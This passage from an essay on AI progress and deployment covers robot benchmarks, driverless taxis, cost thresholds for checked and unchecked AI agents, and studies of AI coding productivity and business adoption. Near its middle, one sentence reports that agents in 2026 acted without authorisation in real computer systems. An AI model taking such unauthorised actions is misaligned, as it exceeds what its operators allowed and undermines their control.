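| Tasks | 18, such as opening a drawer or stacking cups | 50, such as cooking a hot dog |
| Length | At most 25 steps | 6.6 minutes on average for a person |
| Demonstrations per task | 100 | 200 |
| Full success | 89.4% | 12.4% |

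In RLBench the model chooses the next position for the gripper, and a separate program works out how to move there. A household task in BEHAVIOR takes thousands of small movements, and errors compound. If a task took 19 independent actions and the robot succeeded at each 89.4% of the time, it would complete the whole task about 12% of the time. So two robots with similar skill at single actions could produce both of Stanford HAI's figures.

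Length is probably only part of the explanation. Larchenko and colleagues report that their robot confused moments that looked alike, such as picking up a radio at the start of a task and putting it back at the end. It had also learned only from successful demonstrations, so it had no examples of what to do after a mistake.

Neither number measures performance in a real home. BEHAVIOR's contestants trained on the same 50 tasks that the organisers tested, whereas a household robot could face tasks it hadn't trained on. RLBench's score also depends heavily on the conditions. With ten demonstrations per task instead of 100, Zhu and colleagues' success rate fell to 60.1%, and when objects could also start at any angle, it fell to 53.3%. On four tasks with a physical robot, the success rate was 65%, ranging from 50% for picking fruit to 90% for taking apart a pipe. Comparing that result with the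 simulated score doesn't isolate the effect of using a physical robot, because the tasks were different and the team again used few demonstrations.

The 12% is also out of date. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second-placed team in the 2026 challenge completed 41.2% of its attempts at 100 tasks. The organisers had cut the time limit from twice the average human time to one and a half times.

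Half of the 2026 tasks were new, which makes the two years harder to compare. The 2025 winners entered again with a larger team and finished ninth. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's score with partial credit rose from 0.260 to 0.371 on the 50 tasks that appeared in both years. It was 0.392 over all 100, which implies about 0.413 on the new ones. The new tasks were slightly easier for their system, but not nearly enough to explain why the best teams' rate of full success more than tripled. The simulated robot was the same model in both years, so better software produced the improvement.

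Some of that software was a general-purpose language model. On 14 tasks, Larchenko and colleagues let an agent running GPT-6 Astra control the robot. It averaged 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the model they had trained specifically for housework. They had picked those tasks because the agent did better on them in trials, so the comparison favors the agent. But another team's GPT-6 Astra agent, cited by He and colleagues, completed 37% of all 100 tasks with one attempt at each. It averaged over 400 minutes per task, including preparation, while a person takes about six.

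These results seem to weaken LeCun's claim that language models can't cope with the physical world, at least for planning. The claim is still plausible for fine control. Anthropic found that language models handled objects far better when they supervised a trained robot model than when they moved the robot themselves. But the trained model usually did slightly better without a supervisor, except on tasks it couldn't do alone.

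### Early driverless cars and missed dates

Driverless cars have a much longer record than household robots. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon steered itself for about 98% of a trip across the United States, while researchers worked the pedals. In 2004 DARPA, a research agency of the US military, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best one covered about seven miles of a roughly 140-mile course. A year later five vehicles finished a similar course. In 2007 several vehicles completed a mock city course with traffic, and in 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo.

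After such fast progress, many people expected to ride in driverless cars soon, but three forecasts from the 2010s all failed. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. General Motors planned to launch a driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

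Lee explains why the remaining progress was so hard to predict. About ten years ago, he says, Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and observers tried to extrapolate to 99.99%. That improvement requires a hundredfold cut in errors, or between six and seven halvings. Suppose the software had reached 99% at the start of 2016 and its error rate then halved at a steady pace:

| Time for errors to halve | When it reaches 99.99% |
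|---|---|
| 1 year | 2022 |
| 18 months | Late 2025 |
| 2 years | 2029 |

Slightly different estimates of the pace give dates that are years apart. Progress would also have looked slow throughout, because the success rate could rise by less than one percentage point. Someone who watched the cars do well on ordinary streets in 2016 and again in 2019 could easily have concluded that little had changed, even if the cars were making a quarter as many errors.

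The halvings weren't automatic, and failures on public roads set companies back. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and the company suspended its tests. Waymo began charging for rides near Phoenix that December, but kept a human in the driver's seat for most rides. In October 2020, it opened a service to the public with no one in the driver's seat. The forecasts of driverless cars by about 2020 therefore came true almost exclusively in a few suburbs.

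### Driverless taxis in use

In August 2023, California allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise lost its permits that October after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors closed the service in December 2024. Waymo's weekly paid trips in California rose from near zero in mid-2023 to about 284,000 by late 2025, according to state regulator data compiled by Stanford HAI.

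By then Waymo had roughly 2,500 driverless taxis in five main cities: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The taxis made around 450,000 trips a week, or about 26 a day per car. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go service grew from 1.5 million rides in 2022 to 4 million in 2024 and about 11 million in 2025. Firms such as Wayve and Mobileye are active in Europe but don't publish comparable figures.

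The safety figures look good, but the most useful ones come from Waymo itself. The company compared its crashes up to September 2025 with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. By that estimate, human drivers would have had 198 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo's cars had 8. Waymo's cars also had lower rates of injury crashes overall and of crashes severe enough to set off an airbag.

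US regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Companies filed about 10 to 25 reports a month in the first years after 2021, and more than 80 in many months of late 2024 and 2025. Waymo accounts for the largest share. Far more of these cars were on the road by then, so the increase doesn't mean that they became more dangerous. Testing Waymo's claim would require the distance driven as well as the monthly count.

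Deaths are much harder to compare than injuries. Americans suffer a little over one road death for every 100 million miles they drive. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower, a fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a fatal crash. The same arithmetic applies to Sifakis's standard of one failure in 100 million hours, but showing that Waymo's cars meet it would take far longer.

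A California regulator let a company deploy driverless taxis without the proof that Sifakis's standard requires, so if "mature" means meeting that standard, premise 3 of the argument from immaturity is false for taxis. A defender of the argument could use a weaker meaning, such as crashing less often than human drivers. Premise 3 then fits Waymo's history much better, since the company spent more than ten years on development before it offered the public rides without a driver. But the weaker meaning makes premise 2 harder to defend, because Waymo's cars seem to meet that standard where they operate.

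Waymo drives only in areas it has mapped in detail, and most of its riders in 2025 lived in places with mild or dry weather, so its record is weak evidence of how its cars would handle a snowstorm in Minneapolis. Staff in a remote centre can also help when a car gets stuck. Trips that need this help aren't fully autonomous, and the total number of trips doesn't show how common they are. The service has replaced most of the driving work if one person can look after fifty cars, but would have replaced little of it if every car needed its own helper.

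### What the sceptics got right

Sceptics were right about the timing of driverless cars for most of a decade. In 2012, someone could have argued from the technology's immaturity that driverless cars would not be common by 2020, and every premise would have held up well. The cars were not yet reliable in rare situations, and that reliability took a long time to develop.

Skeptics of driverless cars were often wrong about what would happen next. Someone who concluded from the missed deadlines in 2019 that driverless taxis were decades away would have been proved wrong in Phoenix's suburbs within two years and in several large cities within six.

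Brooks's predictions are a good test because he gave a separate date for each version of the technology. He published them on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every January since. He expected a driverless taxi service with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours no earlier than 2021. Waymo opened near Phoenix a few months before that, so he was close. He expected a service with pickup and drop-off anywhere within part of a major city no earlier than 2032. Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, so this prediction was about eight years too cautious if a car that can call for remote help counts as driverless.

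Lee did better with a longer wager. In 2010 he and his friend Ryan Avent bet on the future of autonomous vehicles, and Lee won when the bet came due in March 2026. He often argues that machines in the physical world take longer than people expect. But his win settled only the terms of the bet, and Waymo's service was spreading quickly at the time.

Waymo succeeded by narrowing the job. It chose which cities to serve, mapped their streets and kept people available to help. LeCun was right that no car can drive everywhere, but Waymo was already carrying hundreds of thousands of passengers a week when he said so. Driverless subways raise the same objection to premise 1, but Waymo's cars share public roads with cyclists, roadworks and drunk pedestrians, which shows that redesign can work outside simple environments.

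### How far driving generalises

Driving is easier to automate than other physical work in several ways. A car's job is to avoid touching things, so it doesn't have to manage contact forces. A confused car can usually slow down or stop, whereas a robot that stops halfway through frying an egg will ruin it. Roads also have standard markings and rules, which kitchens don't. Driverless cars are therefore good evidence about other navigation tasks but much weaker evidence about cooking or nursing.

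Even robots that work well may spread slowly. About six years ago Lee visited Starship, a company whose small, simple wheeled robots deliver lunch on university campuses. The robots worked well, and Lee wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but most places still don't have its robots. Lee suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profit margins held them back, which would mean that mature technology isn't enough for wide deployment.

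Lee and Cotra disagree most sharply about what she calls *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI systems with enough robots, mines, factories and power plants to maintain and expand themselves if every human died. This is far more demanding than running a robotaxi service, because there would be no people to handle the exceptions. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

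Cotra and Lee disagree partly about whether robots are limited mainly by their software or their hardware. Cotra thinks the limit is mostly software, as it was for driverless cars, and that training on a very broad range of physical tasks will produce general skill, as broad training did for language models. The BEHAVIOR results support her to some extent, since success more than tripled without any change to the robot's hardware. But BEHAVIOR runs in simulation, where motors don't wear out, and Lee's main concern is that a robot that breaks down after a week is useless to most businesses, however good its software is.

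Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many robots self-sufficient AI would need. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, while Lee has in mind 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots. Cotra believes that companies make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If production started at 10,000 and doubled annually, companies would have built about 10 million after ten years, which might be enough on Cotra's view, but they would need more than 13 years to reach Lee's lower figure. Lee doesn't think current robots should count towards the total, because none has a hand or a working life comparable to a person's.

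Knowledge is another obstacle. Lee points out that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks, because much of what the workers know isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that work because automating it is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

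Lee expects most automation to resemble a robotaxi service, in which a specialised machine does 95 to 99% of a job and a person does the rest. A robot bolted to a factory floor doesn't need legs if somebody brings it the parts. Such automation could transform an industry even if self-sufficient AI remained far away. Lee says he would change his mind if companies began making large numbers of cheap, reliable humanoid robots, even ones with poor hands. Cotra would move her forecast for the robot route to a later date if general-purpose robots stopped improving over the next few years.

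## How unreliable systems come into wide use

A machine doesn't have to work every time if it leaves part of the job to a person, as in Lee's robotaxi model. This counts against premise 3 of the argument from immaturity, that companies deploy systems only once they are mature. Whether companies wait depends largely on how much a failure would harm them and how easily someone can catch it.

### When an agent saves money

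Suppose that closing a department's monthly expenses takes a clerk most of a day and costs the company h. The company could let an agent try first, at a cost of c for computing. The clerk then checks the result, at a cost of k, and does the job by hand if the agent got it wrong. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average cost is:

c + k + (1 − p)h

This is cheaper than having the clerk do everything when:

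p > (c + k) / h

With h at $200, c at $10 and k at $30, the threshold is a 20% success rate. An agent that succeeds 25% of the time is therefore worth using, because each success saves $160 while each failure wastes only $40.

If nobody checks the work, the company saves k but bears the full loss from every failure, such as money paid to the wrong account and the time spent recovering it. Call the average loss L. The cost is then c + (1 − p)L, which is less than h when:

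p > 1 − (h − c) / L

If L is $10,000, the threshold is 98.1%.

| Agent's success rate | Clerk alone | Agent with a check | Agent without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $200 | $210 | $8,510 |
| 25% | $200 | $190 | $7,510 |
| 50% | $200 | $140 | $5,010 |
| 95% | $200 | $50 | $510 |
| 99% | $200 | $42 | $110 |
| 99.9% | $200 | $40 | $20 |

An increase in the success rate from 15% to 25% would look small on a chart of test results, but it turns a loss of $10 per job into a saving of $10. A company with thousands of these jobs might start using agents for all of them. A much larger increase, from 50% to 95%, would not lead to unsupervised use, because the agent would still cost $510 per job without a check. Deployment can therefore grow quickly while measured progress is slow, and even fast progress can leave full autonomy out of reach.

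Removing the clerk requires a success rate higher than 98.1%. A company that already has a clerk checking an agent's work pays about $44 per job at that rate, not $200, so unchecked work has to cost less than $44 to save money. This happens when p exceeds 1 − k / (L − h), which is 99.7% here. If better software cut the cost of a check from $30 to $10, the required rate would rise to 99.9%. Cheaper checks make it easier for a company to start using an agent, but they also give it less reason to stop checking the agent's work.

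These thresholds vary widely between jobs. If the agent writes summaries of meetings and a bad one costs $250 in confusion and repeated work, the threshold for unchecked use is only 24%. The formula also assumes the clerk never makes a mistake. If the clerk made a $10,000 mistake in one month out of a hundred, doing the job by hand would cost $300 on average, and the threshold for unchecked use would fall to 97.1%.

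### Failures that the checker misses

The 20% threshold assumes that the clerk catches every failure. Suppose the clerk catches only a share d of them, and each of the others costs the company L. Checked use then pays when:

p > 1 − (h − c − k) / (dh + (1 − d)L)

| Share of failures the clerk catches | Success rate the agent needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 99% | 46% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 90% | 86% |
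| 50% | 97% |

If a clerk misses one failure in twenty, the success rate an agent needs to be worth using rises from 20% to 77%. So when failures are expensive, the quality of the checking matters about as much as the quality of the agent. Careful checking is hardest to keep up when an agent is fairly good, because a clerk who has approved forty correct reports in a row may not read the next one carefully.

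Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which a colleague can review before anyone merges it, and any such review leaves a record. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied pull requests in open-source projects and found that most of those written by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review. Projects even approved these pull requests faster, and with less scrutiny, when they came from relative outsiders than when they came from core members. These findings may overstate how much of the code went unchecked, because a contributor may have read the AI's code carefully before submitting it, which would leave no record.

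When people do review AI-generated code, it seems to take them slightly more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people. That is a small increase in k. Neither finding shows how many mistakes reviewers miss, which is the number the calculation depends on most.

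### How companies keep failures cheap

The best evidence on how companies run agents comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed 306 people who build them. Only 86 of the survey respondents described a system in production or in a pilot, and fewer answered each question. Of 60 deployed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. Of 31 deployed agents whose builders described how they evaluated results, 74% relied on human checks and about half used another AI model as a judge, often in combination.

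Builders most often named core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their main concern, so Pan and colleagues asked how unreliable agents reach production. Teams mostly manage this by limiting the harm a failure can do. One agent investigates software outages and writes reports for engineers, but cannot change the live system. Other teams let an agent make changes only in an isolated copy, where a program checks them before they go further. About half of the surveyed agents serve the company's own employees, who can spot a mistake before it reaches a customer.

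Teams also limit what the agent decides. In 16 of the 20 cases covered by interviews, people had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers by looking up the patient's coverage, checking whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifying risks. It works through each step by itself but can't change the order or the goal. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with rigorous automatic tests.

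Some teams reduce checking by having an AI judge score its confidence in each answer. Experts then review the answers with low scores and a random sample of the rest. This lowers the average k, but it works only if the judge is usually less confident in wrong answers than in right ones, and tests of agents' own confidence suggest that this is hard to achieve.

Pan and colleagues found many of the survey's participants through their professional networks, a conference and an online course, so the percentages don't describe the whole industry. Agents have improved a lot since 2025, and companies may now let them take more steps. The survey also covers only deployed systems, so it can't show how many companies decided to wait.

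The survey is still strong evidence against premise 3 if "deploy" includes supervised use, since these teams deployed agents while reliability was their biggest problem. A defender can correctly reply that the premise is about autonomous systems, and that an agent which stops for approval after ten steps isn't one. The survey supports this reply, because teams told the interviewers that they restricted agents' autonomy to improve reliability. But if premise 3 covers only unsupervised work, the argument is much less interesting, because it can't rule out an accounts department where agents do nearly all the work that ten people used to do and one clerk approves the results.

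### Developers who misjudged their own speed

All these thresholds assume that buyers know what they are gaining, but people can be badly wrong about this. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, a randomised trial by METR. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

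Before they began, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time a task took by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, yet afterwards they still believed AI had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI's usefulness. It covered a small group of people who knew their projects extremely well and used early-2025 tools. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that later models might speed up the same people on the same work.

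METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but the margins of error were wide enough to include no effect for either group. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true gains were probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50, so the keenest users were more likely to stay away. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Some also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

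Programmers' reluctance to give up AI shows that they value it, but it is weak evidence of how much time it saves, because programmers in the earlier trial also felt faster than they were. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimates were 3 times for their speed-up and 1.4 to 2 times for the increase in the value of their work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

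Doctors have misjudged AI in a similar way. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews studies of software that listens to appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. Microsoft advertised that its product saved five minutes per appointment. In a randomised trial with 238 physicians, the product made no statistically significant difference to the time they spent on notes, while a competitor's product cut that time by about 10%. In a separate study of 252 physicians, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation, but their beliefs had no overall relationship to the measured changes.

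Lobentanzer blames much of the shortfall on checking, which vendors rarely subtract from the savings they promise. He also attributes the slowdown in METR's first trial to checking, saying that the programmers spent more time reviewing and fixing the AI's code than they saved by not writing it. This is plausible but too simple, because Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown and couldn't rule out several others.

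He also describes a case with higher stakes. Many US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent test on more than 38,000 hospital stays found that, at an alert threshold hospitals might use, the program missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. The program isn't an agent, and doctors still made the decisions. But the case shows that premise 3 can fail even where mistakes can do serious harm, because a buyer who believes the vendor's figures may deploy an immature system without realising it. In 2026 agents also acted without authorisation in real computer systems, so systems can come into use before they are reliable, as well as some time afterwards.

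### More code, less new software

By 2026 it was fairly clear that AI helped programmers write more code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer produced 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

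Only part of that increase came from AI. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with colleagues' output in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and then kept growing with experience. The developers chose when to start, so the estimate is less reliable than one from a randomised trial. The company also gave them unlimited access to AI tools, so other companies would probably gain less.

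The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the engineers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Human reviewers could not keep up with the extra code. The number of pull requests at the company tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took on more of the work, and the share of pull requests they covered rose from 19% to 84%.

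This looks like a company moving from checked use towards unchecked use without anyone deciding the agents were reliable enough. The consequences don't seem to have been disastrous. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers weren't noticeably quicker to fix bugs after merging AI-written code. But He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

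The company's spending also shows why companies tolerate failed attempts. By April 2026 it was paying about $856 a month per developer for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or roughly $19 per pull request. A few minutes of an engineer's time can cost that much, so attempts don't have to succeed often to be worth making. The expensive parts are checking the code and dealing with any mistakes that get through.

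A pull request is still several stages away from being software that somebody uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured each stage for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows how much output rose after developers adopted autocomplete, which suggests code as they type, or agents that work alongside them.

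| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases to users | 10% | 20% |

All the tools together, including agents that work independently in the background, are estimated to have raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%.

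Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code makes up very poorly for a shortage of people to work on it. Putting their estimates into the standard formula for this kind of production gives:

y = (0.75x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here x and y are the factors by which output rises at one stage and the next, with human effort at the next stage held constant. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, which gives a y of about 1.54, close to the measured 51% rise in files. Even if AI produced unlimited code, y would be only about 1.59. When each stage shrinks the increase this much, little of it is left by the time a product reaches users.

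The model is highly simplified, as its designers acknowledge, and they fitted it only to data on autocomplete. Agents did considerably better at the middle stages than the model predicts, probably because they also do work at those stages, such as preparing whole pull requests. If agents take over more of the later stages, the limit on output will rise.

More releases also haven't led to more use so far. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to around 100,000 in April 2026. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the app stores that Demirer and colleagues studied. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The figures also leave out software that companies build for themselves, which may provide much of the benefit. In a McKinsey survey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff,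 Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents.

### How widely businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of businesses had done so in the two weeks to 3 May 2026, and 37% of those with at least 250 employees had. TechInformed, citing a paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reported a figure of just over 21% for the whole second quarter, close to what businesses had predicted six months earlier.

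The Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, which makes it hard to read a long trend from these numbers. It used to ask about AI used "in producing goods or services" and now asks about AI used in any business function. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that adoption grew by 68% in the year to September 2025 under the old question. But Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* argued that growth had stalled by November, citing a drop to 11% in the employment-weighted share, which counts large firms more heavily. Within a few months, that share was 32% under the new question. Most of the jump probably reflects the change in wording, so it doesn't rule out a stall.

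The share of workers who use AI is much higher than the share of firms that do. Allen reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, compared with 18% of firms at the end of the year. This is partly because large firms employ more people and use AI more. Some workers may also use a chatbot without their employer's knowledge. A worker who asks a chatbot for a draft checks it personally and can throw it away, so k and L are both small, and the chatbot doesn't have to be very reliable to be useful.

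Most businesses that use AI use it in only part of their work, with 57% using it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). In a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses, 86% of the owners who used AI used standalone chatbots, but only 18% used agents (The Tribune, *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*, 2026). The owners had all been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they are probably keener on new tools than most small-business owners.

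Agents are spreading fastest in large companies. In McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026, 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Large companies may be better able to afford the engineers and reviewers that agents need, and they can spread the cost of setting up an agent over more jobs.

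Only 37% of respondents thought AI had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before, even though 80% said it made them personally more productive. Tinkoff and colleagues present this as a gap between individual and company results. However, METR's first trial and the study of doctors' notes suggest that some of the 80% may be overestimating their gains. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it relies on respondents' impressions.

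### Electric motors

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people should expect this slow and partial spread. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between improvements in AI's capabilities, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. They argue that the spread depends mostly on how fast people, organisations and institutions can change, and that this change takes decades for a major technology. Where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and caution slow the spread further.

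The main historical example comes from *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), in which the economic historian Paul David studied the arrival of electricity in factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but many factory owners simply replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The big gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Productivity in American manufacturing didn't surge until the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations opened.

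The electric motor worked well long before most factories had one, and Starship's delivery robots also worked well but spread slowly. If AI follows the same pattern, even a capable and reliable agent might take decades to change how most companies work. This argument is separate from the argument that AI is still immature, although both predict slow change.

Critics reply that AI is already spreading much faster than electricity did. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, less than three years after its launch. AI companies' revenues have also grown very quickly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, for example, the monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. To use electricity, a factory owner had to buy motors and perhaps put up a new building, whereas an office worker already has the computer and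 internet connection needed to use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond that user counts exaggerate how much people rely on a technology, since someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user. This is a good objection to relying on the figure of 800 million users, and the Census Bureau's evidence that most firms use AI in only a few functions supports it. The objection is much weaker against the growth in spending, because a company that pays twenty times as much per developer is almost certainly using AI more intensively.

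Coding is also the clearest evidence that organisations can change quickly. In less than a year, the software company went from people writing most of its pull requests to labelling about 90% of them as AI's work, and it handed much of its reviewing to machines. But software is unusually favourable to fast change. Programmers can test code before using it and usually undo a bad change, which keeps L low, and few regulators require a named person to approve each change. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is more convincing for hospitals and banks, where failures do more harm and outside rules limit how quickly they can redesign the work.

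Even the software company's results partly resemble what David described in factories. AI raised developers' output by about 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from no effect. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the code's age from that of the more modern technology used in newer codebases. If old code is the obstacle, as old buildings were for factory owners, the gains from AI will depend partly on how fast companies replace it. Coding agents could speed up that replacement, whereas electric motors couldn't help replace factory buildings.

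## Why present inability does not rule out later arrival

The electric motor worked long before most factories used it well. The argument from immaturity is instead about systems that don't work yet, and it needs premise 4, that the missing capacity will take a long time to mature. People often leave this premise out when they name something that no AI system can do and conclude that none will do it for many years.

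### The missing premise

The shortened argument goes like this:

1. No system can do X now.
2. Therefore, no system will do X by date T.

The conclusion doesn't follow. It needs another premise about the rate of progress, that systems will not improve enough to do X before T.

Suppose an expense agent can reliably do tasks that take a clerk up to an hour, and a company wants it to prepare annual accounts, which take 64 hours. If the agent's time horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, the wait is:

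t = d × log₂(r / a)

Here a is the agent's horizon now, r is the horizon the job requires, and d is the doubling time. Going from one hour to 64 hours takes six doublings.

| Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 years |
| 7 months | 3.5 years |
| 2 years | 12 years |

The agent fails at the annual accounts today in all three cases, so that failure doesn't help us choose between them. It is therefore a bad reason to expect success to come late, but rejecting it gives no reason to expect success soon. Someone who expects the agent to succeed within two years also needs a premise about the rate of progress.

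### Turing on what machines could never do

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied to what he called "arguments from various disabilities". People who make these arguments accept everything machines have done so far but insist that no machine will ever do X. His examples of X include learning from experience, using words properly, having initiative, and enjoying strawberries and cream.

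Turing thought people were generalising from the machines they had seen. Those machines were ugly, built for one narrow purpose, and useless for anything slightly different, so people concluded that all machines must be like that. He compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and there is no point in learning French.

Turing attributed many of the limitations to most machines' small storage capacity. Until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits was very rare, but the computer at Manchester could already hold about 165,000 binary digits. This makes his reply stronger than the purely logical point that present inability does not rule out later ability. Generalising from past failures is reasonable if future machines will resemble past ones in the relevant ways. If a hundred agents with no lasting memory all forget which manager approves travel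 to Lisbon, another such agent will probably forget too, but their failures are poor evidence about an agent that can store what it learns.

Turing responded similarly to an older objection. In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The physicist Douglas Hartree commented in 1949 that this didn't rule out a machine that could learn, though the machines of Lovelace's time didn't seem capable of it. Turing agreed. Lovelace's lack of evidence that a machine could learn was not evidence that none could.

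In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would imitate a person so well that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. No program could do this by 2000. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, which was instructed to play a human character, and picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Turing was right that computers would eventually do this, but his date was about 25 years too early.

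### Experts shortly before a breakthrough

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that even the best experts often can't see a breakthrough coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If so, experts may not be able to supply the missing premise in the argument from present inability, even though they know how hard the remaining problems are.

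Yudkowsky argues that people judge how far off an invention is by how hard it would be to make with their present tools. Not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether the answer is fifty years away or two, and the tools improve in the meantime. He estimates that one computer science graduate in 2017 could do in a week anything the whole field could have done with neural networks about five years earlier.

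He once asked a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom thought human-level AI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other said programs would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The best result at the time was between 50 and 70%.

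Yudkowsky took the hesitation as a sign that the panel had no real model of future progress. But their answers weren't bad. Programs reached 90% on Winograd schemas by 2019, so that forecast barely held or barely failed. The dishwasher forecast held easily, since robots were still struggling with kitchen work in early 2026. The researchers could apparently identify hard problems, but that doesn't mean they could tell whether a problem would take ten years or fifty to solve.

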